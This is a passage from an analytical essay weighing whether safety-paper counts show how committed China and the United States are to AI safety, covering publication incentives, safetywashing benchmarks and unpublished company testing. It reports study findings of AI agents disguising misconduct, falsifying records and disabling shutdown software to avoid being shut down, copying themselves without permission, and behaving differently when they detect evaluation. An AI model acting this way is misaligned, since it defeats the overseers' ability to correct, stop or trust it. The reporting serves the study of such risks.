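The same incentives may even make China look less interested in safety than it is. If three in ten of China's other AI papers existed only because of rewards, and every safety paper would have appeared anyway, China's safety share for 2019–2024 would be 2.1% without the rewards instead of 1.5%. That assumption is extreme, but rewards plausibly inflate other AI papers more than safety papers, since routine applied papers are a natural choice for someone who needs one more publication. An analyst who discounts China's safety papers because of publication pressure should discount its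 other AI papers too.

Cash rewards are an especially poor explanation for Concordia's series because it includes preprints. *PreprintMatch*, a study of which preprints later appear in journals, notes that Chinese universities paid rewards for published papers and not for preprints. Many preprints are later published, so the rewards are still a motive, but a less direct one.

### Fashion

Researchers also gain from choosing a popular subject, because more people will read and cite their work. This incentive can raise the safety share, and there is some evidence that it is strong in China. The *AI Frontier Index* for the first quarter of 2026, from the Sino-Singapore AI Association and Singapore Management University, analysed 118,000 papers from the beginning of 2025 to early 2026. According to Caixin, it found that research in mainland China was the most concentrated on popular directions,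 while American research covered a wider range. Caixin's article gives no figure for the difference.

Concentration on popular subjects raises the safety share only when safety is popular. During the 2010s it would have lowered it. *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, from CSET, the Georgetown center behind ETO, mapped influential AI papers up to 2019. Chinese authors were overrepresented in computer vision, surveillance and industrial applications, while American authors were overrepresented in new deep-learning methods and in AI ethics and safety. Large language models then became the most popular subject in the field, and questions about their safety became popular too. A habit of following popular subjects could explain both China's 1% share for 2017–2021 and its steep rise since, without any change in how much Chinese researchers or officials worry about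 AI.

News of a popular subject also reaches China quickly. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, compared the topics of Chinese and American AI papers and found that China's lag had disappeared by 2018. If safety becomes popular at international conferences, Chinese laboratories can start working on it at once, without instructions from the government.

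The objection that researchers write about safety because it is popular is stronger than the one about bonuses, but safety may be popular partly because researchers are worried. A government can also make a subject popular by funding it. If a ministry offers grants for research on controlling advanced AI, it has spent money on safety, even though the professors who apply may only want the funding. Before dismissing papers as a response to incentives, an analyst needs to find out who created the incentive and how much they spent on it.

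If Chinese researchers are mainly following fashion, their safety papers should cluster in the most popular topics and become less common when attention moves elsewhere. Steady work on unpopular safety problems would be much harder to explain by fashion.

### Are American papers any purer?

American academics rarely receive a cash bonus for a paper, but they need publications to get tenure, and papers at leading conferences help students find jobs. British universities have competed for funding partly on their research record since the Research Assessment Exercise began in 1986. Like the Chinese incentives, these raise output in every subject.

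Researchers in the United States also have strong incentives to write about safety in particular. Philanthropists give grants for this work, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI hire people to do it. Most of the safety papers in the LessWrong conference survey had no known ties to such funders or employers, but students hoping for a grant or a job may have written some of them.

If CMLKevin and Sun are right that China's main developers employ few safety staff, China has fewer jobs of this kind. A Chinese student may then have less to gain from a safety paper than an American student, although some probably hope to work abroad. The objection that authors write about safety for career reasons therefore applies at least as well to the American safety share as to the Chinese one.

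### Papers written with AI

All these comparisons assume that a paper takes considerable human effort, which is becoming less true in every country. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that from 1 October arXiv would limit each submitter to two new submissions a month as a stopgap. She explained that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers. Monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026.

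Many of the additional papers are poor. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and reports that more authors are splitting one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors submit a large number of low-quality papers. A few prolific authors could noticeably change a count as small as Concordia's.

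The surge also makes the recent growth in Concordia's count look less remarkable. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's "artificial intelligence" category grew more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026. Gault attributes the sixfold rise to computer science as a whole, which seems inconsistent with total submissions only doubling. If Concordia's count had grown steadily at a rate of sixfold every two years, it would have risen from 36 papers in June 2025 to about 76 in April 2026, well above the actual 57. The comparison is rough because much of the surge may have come after April.

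Concordia's longer series holds up better. If the 6 papers a month of mid-2023 had grown as fast as papers on large language models until September 2024, and at the sixfold rate after that, there would have been only about 42 in April 2026.

Avasthi, who opposes the limit, argues that AI-assisted work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. If she is right, a safety paper still shows that somebody chose the subject. But writing one used to mean giving up another paper, which a professor with AI tools may no longer have to do.

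arXiv's limit of two submissions a month makes few researchers choose what to submit, because it allows 24 a year, more than most of them write. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the submitter and not to every author, so members of a large team can take turns submitting. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the new limit. If the limit does start to reduce submissions, analysts could mistake the drop in papers for a loss of interest in safety.

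### Do citations or leading venues solve the problem?

Counting only highly cited papers should remove many that were written just to earn a bonus. ETO's shares for 2019–2024 imply that about 13% of Chinese safety papers are in the most-cited 10%, compared with 14% of American ones. If bonuses had inflated the Chinese count with many rarely cited papers, the gap should be much wider.

Collaboration accounts for some of China's good result. Min and colleagues found that joint Chinese-American papers, which count for both countries, attract more citations than either country's work alone. In CSET's data, joint papers made up 24% of each country's highly cited AI papers in 2019. Size also helps, because a large research community can supply many citations itself. Highly cited Chinese AI papers received only 35% of their citations from outside China.

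Citations can also be manipulated. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for moving it. Romania paid authors for papers in indexed journals, and *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (2023) cites an analysis which found that the payments raised output but not impact. A citation filter would have caught that. But the 2023 paper also points to evidence of self-citation and citation stacking in Romanian journals, possibly to improve their scores, and the filter would not catch papers that benefited from these practices.

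Selective conferences are harder to manipulate because reviewers reject most submissions. China's share of papers at 13 leading AI conferences rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, according to CSET, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%. 刘 (2026) reports in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* that a Chinese state research institute still found fewer highly cited papers from China than from the United States at top AI conferences. These figures cover all AI research. For safety research, the LessWrong survey shows a large worldwide rise in papers at three selective conferences, so thin papers can't fully explain the growth. However, the survey doesn't divide the papers by country.

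Chinese universities have used some of the same rankings to decide which authors to pay for their papers. Zhejiang University raised its reward for *Nature* and *Science* papers from $6,000 in 2002 to $45,000 in 2015, while its reward for *PLOS One* papers fell from $900 to nothing. An analyst who counts only papers in top-ranked journals will keep the ones that earned their authors the most money. The filter still improves the average quality of the papers, but it can't separate authors who care about safety from those who want the reward.

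Citation filters may be more useful against thin AI-written papers, which few researchers are likely to cite. But citations take years to accumulate, so analysts can't yet rely on them for papers from 2026, when such papers were most numerous.

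## Is research on robustness and evaluation evidence of concern for safety?

Citation filters can't show why somebody wrote a safety paper, but the paper's subject may offer some evidence. Many safety papers are about robustness or safety evaluation, and both kinds of work have uses unrelated to preventing serious harm.

In robustness research, a team typically looks for inputs that make a model break its rules, measures how often those inputs succeed, and proposes a defence. In safety evaluation, researchers test for dangerous abilities or tendencies, or check whether a model's safeguards hold. Academics can do either on existing models, without paying to train a new one. ETO's definition of safety covers both. Concordia leaves most security research out of its count but keeps research on attacks against frontier models, which *The State of AI Safety in China* treats as both safety and security.

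### Who else uses this work?

Companies need robust models whether or not they care about AI safety, because customers won't pay for ones that fail. A driverless car has to read a dirty road sign, and a shopping agent must not obey instructions that a stranger has planted. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI, part of Tencent, have studied attacks on shopping agents. AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter, also mentions a security framework for the AI agent OpenClaw from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay and so has a commercial reason to want secure agents.

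Censors also benefit from research on defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. A defence that stops users from extracting weapons advice can also stop them from raising a banned political subject. Armed forces want image recognition that an enemy can't fool, and they take an interest in chatbots too. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), for example, lists a paper on jailbreak defence from China's National University of Defense Technology.

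Evaluations can double as measures of capability. PACEbench, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners, measures how well models can break into realistic computer networks. Defenders can use the scores to prepare, but an attacker could also use them to choose a model.

Other evaluations serve regulators. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, the state think tank CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT's own safety benchmark has narrowed. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the first version in April 2024 included topics such as "appeal for power", but the early 2025 update reported only on hallucination, models' tendency to make things up. Hallucination can cause harm, but it is also a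 defect any company would want to fix.

### Safetywashing

Some safety research may also raise safety scores only by making models more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this in existing benchmarks. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of those tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and each model's result on it became its capabilities score.

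Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. They scored every benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means that the order is identical, 0% that there is no relation, and −100% that the order is reversed. They called any correlation under 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

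| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on overseeing stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Robustness to questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
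| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, including scores on some robustness tests but not others. More capable language models did better on ANLI and similar older tests, but they were no better at resisting jailbreaks. For image models, accuracy on naturally confusing photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to deliberately altered pixels had a −41.8% correlation. This matters for ETO's Chinese count because Chinese researchers concentrate on computer vision, where a "robustness" paper may only describe a better image classifier.

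A high correlation suggests that ordinary progress will probably improve a property without special effort, so work on that property is weaker evidence that anyone gave something up for safety. The property can still be important, and a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good. The study compared benchmarks, not papers, so its "around half" can't be used to halve a country's publication count.

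Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) later confirmed the general problem in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same supposed property. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests did measure something distinct, but models that scored well on them also tended to refuse harmless requests.

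Even within one benchmark, the answer can depend on the scoring. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe records of an AI agent's actions. A measure that weighted both kinds of record equally correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly identified correlated at only 0.16. On R-Judge's headline score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings across the field.

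This research suggests that jailbreak defence is fairly distinct from capability, because larger models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak. But companies and censors have their own reasons to pay for it, so work on a subject can be distinct from capability and still be weak evidence of concern for safety.

### Testing papers one at a time

An analyst can ask who funded a paper, what harm it addresses, and whether a company or a censor would have wanted it even without a concern for safety. Several papers on Concordia's lists can serve as examples.

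*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains about 21,000 harmful questions in 66 categories. Seven of the eight authors list the Shanghai AI Laboratory as an affiliation, so it was probably the main funder. The harms range from insults and adult content to malware and weapons. The categories for rumours and government secrets would suit a censor, but the benchmark also includes illegitimate surveillance as a harm and draws on the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. Almost any chatbot company would find it useful.

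Alibaba's Qwen-72B answered 94% of the plain questions safely but only 7% of those the researchers had strengthened with attacks. The laboratory's own InternLM2-20B fell from 98% to 30%. Publishing those figures took some candour, but it didn't require anyone to hold back a model.

*FLAMES* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists China's National Key R&D Program, the Shanghai municipality and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as funders, so public money did reach safety evaluation. Its 2,251 Chinese prompts cover discrimination, physical and financial harm, privacy, lawbreaking, traditional values and the protection of defence secrets. One prompt asks for help with an email telling recruiters to hire only unmarried, childless women. A regulator might welcome parts of the benchmark, but most of it covers consumer protection that a company would need before selling a chatbot in China.

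Huang and colleagues spent only about 68,000 yuan (less than $10,000) on prompts and labelling, not counting salaries and computing. They paid about 10 yuan for each prompt and 2 yuan to label each of roughly 22,900 answers. A national programme listed in the acknowledgements is evidence of official support, but not of a large sacrifice.

*AutoControl Arena*, a 2026 paper from Fudan University, is harder to explain by commerce or censorship. It describes a system that automatically creates simulated environments for testing AI agents. In the tests, weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their misconduct as legitimate behaviour. AI Safety in China doesn't name a funder. A company selling agents might want to know about hidden misconduct, but a censor would have little use for the test. Disguised misconduct is close to loss of control, so the choice of subject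 is better evidence that the researchers were worried about AI itself.

The same issue of the newsletter describes a study by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state-owned phone company China Mobile. The study found that agents that expected to be shut down sometimes falsified records to keep running. In difficult scenarios, eight of the ten models misbehaved more than 65% of the time, and better reasoning did not reduce the problem.

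Motives are just as mixed in American research. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models lie under pressure, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. The work came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers. It addresses deception directly, but companies also want assistants their customers can trust.

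The backers of Desai and colleagues' study of benchmarks included the US National Science Foundation, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. AI developers have a use for better tests, but some of the findings are awkward for them. The accuracy score from a test called BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, and the study suggests that this score measures reasoning more than bias.

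### Does the motive matter?

A defence against jailbreaks reduces risk regardless of why it was developed. Li and colleagues found that having another model reword each prompt cut the success rate of attacks on one open model, Mistral-7B, from 94% to 25%. Anyone can adopt that defence, including a developer who cares only about preventing dangerous uses. A measure of how much China contributes to making AI safer should therefore include such work, even if it might also be useful to censors.

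Methods built for one purpose can serve a later policy. In November 2025 CAICT published tests of 15 Chinese coding models, in which non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the organisation has since invited Chinese companies to register for a new round. If the government later required tests of whether models help with pathogens, CAICT would already have testers and contacts at the companies. But its earlier benchmark narrowed to hallucination, a warning that an institution able to test for severe risks may still not do so.

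The overlap inflates Western counts as well. ETO applies its broad definition to every country, and Western researchers created many of the benchmarks that turned out to correlate with capability, including TruthfulQA. Ren, Basart and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results from a version of BBQ as a safety metric when those scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability. If an analyst removes dual-use research from China's total but not from America's, the method itself will create a difference between them.

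Research on robustness and evaluation is valuable, but that doesn't make it good evidence of commitment to safety. If a company would have funded a robustness paper even without any concern for safety, the paper is almost no evidence of such concern. Researchers who are sincerely worried about AI also write dual-use papers, so the many sceptics who treat these papers as a sign of insincerity are mistaken too.

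### Subjects with fewer other customers

Papers on loss of control and biological misuse are better evidence of concern for safety because companies and censors have less reason to want them. A late-2025 issue of AI Safety in China describes a Shanghai AI Laboratory study of AI agents in which more than half of the 21 models showed some tendency to copy themselves without permission. The same issue covers SafeProtein, which tests whether protein-design models will produce harmful proteins despite their safety filters. Researchers from three Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton wrote it, so it would also count as an American paper.

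Companies have some interest in reducing biological risks, since a biotechnology firm could be ruined if its model helped to cause an outbreak. But they have a much stronger commercial reason to stop a shopping agent from being tricked. Biological safety can also conflict with capability, as the WMDP result suggests, because models that are better at biology in general are usually better at the dangerous parts too.

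Research on overseeing models more capable than their supervisors, sometimes called superalignment, is less clear-cut evidence of concern for safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covered Chinese papers on it, and a Peking University group had already worked on having weaker models correct stronger ones. This research addresses a central worry about advanced AI, but scores on two datasets commonly used in it, QuALITY and GPQA, correlated strongly with capability. A better way to supervise a model is often also a better way to train it. An analyst would have to check whether a paper tests for deception or other misbehaviour, or only for more correct answers.

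CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, so Chinese scientists who study it are probably not just following official demand. Their research is therefore stronger evidence that they are concerned about safety, but not that the state is.

### Recounting without dual-use papers

Papers on robustness and evaluation need sorting by purpose. Removing them all from the count would be too crude, because it would exclude the Fudan study, the self-replication test and SafeProtein. The late-2025 and spring 2026 issues of Concordia's newsletter list a total of 25 recent Chinese papers, which can be roughly sorted by their titles and summaries.

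| Main subject | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, or biological and other scientific misuse | 4 | 3 | 7 | 28% |
| Attacks, defences and safeguards that ordinary products also need | 4 | 7 | 11 | 44% |
| Unclear, including most work on models' inner workings | 5 | 2 | 7 | 28% |

Some of these placements are debatable. One of the papers classed as unclear describes a way to erase hazardous knowledge from a model, which could also be used to erase politically unwelcome knowledge. The newsletter's editors chose the papers for readers interested in frontier risks, so the 28% in the top row is probably too high for Chinese safety research as a whole.

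If these shares held for the 57 papers that Concordia counted in April 2026, 32 would remain after removing the dual-use work, and 16 after also removing the unclear papers. The effect on a comparison with the United States depends on how much dual-use work American researchers do. The next table applies invented shares to ETO's totals for 2019–2024.

| Dual-use papers removed | Chinese papers left | American papers left | American total as a multiple of China's |
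|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,772 | 11,829 | 1.75 |
| 44% from each country | 3,792 | 6,624 | 1.75 |
| 60% from China, 40% from the US | 2,709 | 7,097 | 2.62 |
| 40% from China, 60% from the US | 4,063 | 4,732 | 1.16 |

If dual-use work makes up the same share of papers in both countries, removing it lowers both totals but does not change the ratio between them. A sceptic who discounts China's output because of dual-use work therefore has to show that such work makes up a larger share of Chinese papers than of American ones.

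The recount also affects the assessment of China's growth. Concordia counted 6 papers a month in mid-2023. If 28% of these were on the more informative subjects, growth at the rate of large-language-model papers would have raised the number on those subjects to about 6 a month by April 2026, well below the estimate of 16. If all of the 2023 papers were on those subjects, the same growth would have produced 21 a month, and 16 would be a decline relative to large-language-model papers. Such a decline is unlikely, because Concordia's 2024 report described Chinese evaluations as moving beyond toxicity, bias and content security towards power-seeking and chemical or biological misuse. The informative subjects were therefore probably a smaller part of the total in 2023 than they are now.

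## How much safety work never appears as a paper?

Sorting papers by subject misses safety work that nobody wrote up. A company can spend months testing a model, retrain it because of the results, and publish nothing. If Chinese companies do a lot of this, paper counts understate China's commitment to safety. American companies keep work private too, so accounting for unpublished work could shift the comparison in favor of either country.

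### What stays out of the databases

Before releasing a model, developers often try to make it misbehave (red teaming) and measure what it can do. Most of the results stay inside the company or appear as a line in an announcement. When Tencent (2026) announced its latest large language model, Hy4, on 4 November, it reported in half a sentence that the model's hallucination rate in internal evaluations was 7.2%, down from 12.95% in a preview version. An academic team might have published a paper on that result.

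Safeguards built into a product leave even less of a record. Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to reduce the risk of misuse. Such a decision may make a model less capable, which would make the decision better evidence of commitment than most papers. But it isn't a research finding, so nobody is likely to submit it to a journal.

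A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and tests, usually published at release. Anthropic and OpenAI have published them for their major models for several years, usually on their own websites. Chinese developers have more often published technical reports that deal mainly with training and performance. System cards aren't scholarly articles, so ETO will usually miss them, however much testing they describe. It will also miss blog posts and company safety policies.

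Governments keep some testing confidential as well. Since 2023, China has required companies to assess the security of most public chatbots and file them with the internet regulator, which publishes a list of approved services but not the assessments. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that Chinese authorities have also started building their own benchmark to evaluate models, with data leaks and hallucinations among the concerns.

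Britain's state institute has tested American companies' models before release, and some of its findings have appeared as a few paragraphs in those companies' system cards. The British government pays for that work, but it adds nothing to Britain's publication count. This may partly explain why the count looks small compared with the government's other efforts. Classified military testing is also missing from every country's total.

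Some analysts have tried to give countries credit for work outside papers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into tiers from S down to D. For testing, the top tier requires red teaming, evaluation of whole systems and assessment before deployment, while red teaming alone is enough for tier B. Another part of the rating depends on whether a country's developers publish safety-testing records for specific systems, including in system cards. Hy4's card would count there even if ETO missed it. If a developer tested just as thoroughly but kept the records private, its country would get no credit on that item.

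### Safety results for 31 of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, carried out the broadest check on what Chinese companies disclose. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays the findings from Reuters.

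The researchers found a published safety result they could match to the specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine of those results were available at or before launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. For the other 13, the company apparently disclosed something about safety, but no result that matched the model.

The 3.6% includes releases whose safety results were published after launch, as most of the 31 results were. The share with results published at launch was 1.1%, although Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg opinion column *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes the 3.6% as the share of releases "accompanied by" a published safety report. The delay matters to anyone who adopted a model in its first weeks, although the company may have had the results all along.

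The review measures what companies disclose, and they may have tested privately. The South China Morning Post has reported that DeepSeek runs evaluations for frontier risks without publishing them. Many of the 813 releases probably went through the regulator's required security assessment, though much of that assessment concerns political content.

Dividing by the total number of releases is also a problem. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, which must include many small models and minor variants, and few developers anywhere would write a separate safety report for every one of those. Counting only each company's most capable models might give a higher rate. The reported figures also include no American companies, so they can't show whether China is behind the United States, or by how much.

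The lack of a published result can be weak evidence that a company didn't test a release. Suppose, for illustration, that the nine companies tested half of their 857 releases, or about 428. They published results for 31, so they would have tested about 397 of the 826 releases without a published result. Learning that a release has no published result would therefore lower the chance that the company tested it only from 50% to 48%.

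Suppose another group of companies also tests half of its models, but publishes results for nine in ten of the models it tests. Out of 100 models, 45 have published results, and the companies tested only 5 of the other 55. A missing result lowers the chance that a model was tested from 50% to 9%. A missing result is strong evidence of neglect only when the company normally publishes. A major model released without a system card by Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore be stronger evidence of neglect than the same omission by most Chinese developers before this autumn.

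This calculation may be too generous to the Chinese companies, because it assumes that their decision to publish a result doesn't depend on what the result is. Developers readily advertise high scores in coding and mathematics. A company with reassuring safety results could advertise those too, so if it publishes none, its results might be bad or it might not have any. But that inference depends on customers caring about safety. If they choose a model for its price and performance, even a good safety score has little advertising value, and publishing it invites critics to look for flaws.

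### The change in autumn 2026

Since SemiAnalysis's cut-off date, several Chinese companies have disclosed much more. Tencent's system card for Hy4 runs to 81 pages and includes independent evaluations of frontier risks. Thorbecke says no major Chinese AI company had published such evaluations before. 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the card covers test methods, results and known risks. It adds that Tencent said the card continues its practice of disclosing safety evaluations alongside releases.

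On 4 November Tencent promised to release the card and the model's weights, the numbers that let others run it, "in the coming days". It released both on 20 November. By SemiAnalysis's standard, the card was on time if "launch" means the release of the weights, and 16 days late if it means the original announcement.

That announcement also described Hy4 as moving into the next stage of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to improve AI systems. Tencent had used Hy4 to optimise the infrastructure for training smaller models. Many researchers consider recursive self-improvement one of the more dangerous directions in AI because it could outpace human oversight. The 81-page card took work and exposed Tencent to criticism, but there is no sign that the company slowed its work on recursive self-improvement to make room for safety.

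According to Thorbecke, DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. The company risked an embarrassing result, so its decision is better evidence of concern than a general statement about responsible AI. The strength of that evidence depends on whether DeepSeek would have published a bad result or delayed a release because of one.

A different test of a DeepSeek model shows how outsiders can learn about unpublished safety work. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or special access, and the group used the public interface open to any developer.

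V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 systems in scenarios involving blackmail, dangerous tools and explicit instructions to allow a shutdown. Somebody at DeepSeek may have worked on those problems without writing a paper, or the improvement may be a by-product of better instruction-following, which customers want anyway. The remaining failures were serious. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when it was only warned that shutdown was imminent, compared with 2% when it was explicitly told to allow it. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

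Other disclosures came from the companies themselves. The article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), in the state-owned Global Times, reports that DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks on its website. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sets stricter safety requirements for releasing the most advanced models. MiniMax disclosed that its M4 model had been able to attack the company's infrastructure during testing and training, which prompted the company to strengthen its defences. A university group would probably have published a paper on a finding like that.

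These examples are recent and come mostly from an opinion column, state media and the companies' own publicity. Several motives could explain them. Thorbecke points to the debate abroad and growing pressure at home, where officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. If companies are preparing for a law, their new documents are better evidence of the government's priorities than of their own. The press coverage of SemiAnalysis's figures in October may also have contributed. Once journalists report which companies publish safety results, a system card becomes good publicity, and Goodhart's law applies to system cards as it does to papers.

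Even so, the change looks real, and it barely affects China's publication count. An analyst relying on ETO would miss most of what Chinese developers did about safety that autumn.

### Are Western companies more open?

Western companies also hold back research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers, largely to protect its competitive position. DeepMind is based in London, so such limits can reduce both the British and American counts. An embargo only delays a paper, but it lowers the counts for the most recent months, which analysts use to judge whether a country is changing.

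A broader measure of transparency has fallen too. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a summary of Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. All three companies are American, so transparency, like commitment to safety, varies within a single country.

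The index covers much more than safety, and a company that stops disclosing the size of its training data may be testing for dangerous abilities as carefully as before. Stanford's comparison of published test scores is more relevant. Nearly all leading developers published results on standard capability tests, but few published results on standard tests of bias, harmful requests and similar problems. According to Fudan University, Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of these safety tests. Other American developers may still have tested for such problems, since their system cards often describe tests they designed themselves. But the comparison shows that developers outside China also publish capability scores while saying little about standard safety tests.

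The outside evaluations that companies cite also have limits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) finds that most third-party evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. They can test a model's answers but can't easily check whether the company restricts access to dangerous versions or whether its internal monitoring works. Those safeguards matter a great deal for models that a company uses itself and never releases, and they may account for much of the hidden safety work at American companies.

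Some disclosure is becoming mandatory. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. A framework published because of this law is little evidence of the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The law is some evidence of what Illinois legislators want, but as a state law it isn't evidence of a federal priority.

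The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades individual companies rather than treating a country as a single actor. It covers risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The evidence includes a survey of the companies, which can reveal practices they have never written up, though survey answers are harder to verify than papers. Because information sharing is one of the graded areas, a secretive company can lose marks even if its safeguards are good.

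### Do Chinese developers use what Chinese academics publish?

Publication counts can also overstate how much a country is doing to make AI safer. If a Chinese university team invents a defence against jailbreaks and no developer adopts it, the paper counts towards China's total without making any Chinese product safer. Most of China's key research groups are at universities, so this could affect a large part of the count.

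The most detailed account of a Chinese developer's methods comes from Alibaba. In April 2025 the company and a state standards institute published a report on large language models with a chapter on safety, which AI Safety in China summarised. Alibaba said it red-teamed its models extensively before deployment. It said it had built a platform called Moyu to simulate attacks under realistic conditions, and a program called RedChain to generate attacks automatically, including attacks that use images or several messages.

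Once a model is in use, a library of approved answers handles common questions. If the library has no answer, filters screen the user's question and the model's reply for harmful or non-compliant content. Alibaba had adapted its input filter from Meta's Prompt Guard to block fewer harmless requests. The company also used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, and direct preference optimisation, a Stanford method of training on human preferences. RedChain was based on LangChain, an American open-source toolkit.

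All the outside methods and tools named in the summary are therefore American. This is only weak evidence that Alibaba ignores Chinese academics, because the summary is short and the company may use published ideas without naming them. But it suggests that Chinese safety papers are not the main source of the safeguards in Alibaba's products. A Chinese developer can protect its users with methods from papers that count towards another country's total, and American companies can likewise use Chinese research.

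The subjects differed too. Alibaba's practices mostly concerned compliance with Chinese rules, and according to the newsletter, the report did not discuss catastrophic risks. Chinese academics were already publishing on those risks. An analyst who judged Alibaba's work by those papers in early 2025 would therefore have expected more attention to severe dangers than the company described. The disclosures of autumn 2026 suggest that some developers have since moved closer to the academics' concerns.

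Some research has a more direct route into products. The same issue of the newsletter lists a paper by Renmin University and Ant Group on adapting models to individual users' preferences. A company that helps write a paper is more likely to use the method, although joint authorship doesn't prove that it has. Academic tests can be useful without such a partnership, since a regulator or customer can act on Fangcun's findings even if DeepSeek does not.

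Limited staff may be a bigger obstacle than indifference. If Chinese developers have as few safety staff as CMLKevin and Sun estimate, they can try out only a fraction of the frontier safety papers that Chinese researchers publish every month. Benchmarks also need maintenance after publication, but they stay in a publication count whether or not anyone still updates them. Under the heading "Abandoned?", ChinAI checked what had become of three Chinese safety benchmarks.

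An analyst could investigate whether developers adopt academic research by using the references in Tencent's 81-page system card and in American cards to see which methods came from universities, and where those universities are. A more demanding test would be to check whether Chinese models now resist the attacks that Chinese academics have published defences against.

### Which way does the error run?

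Counting papers underestimates a country's safety effort when its companies leave work unpublished, and overestimates it when nobody uses the papers. Either error can be large enough to change which country ranks higher.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 100 | 60 |
| Papers whose methods developers use | 10 | 15 |
| Unpublished safety projects that affect products | 20 | 80 |
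| All safety work that affects products | 30 | 95 |

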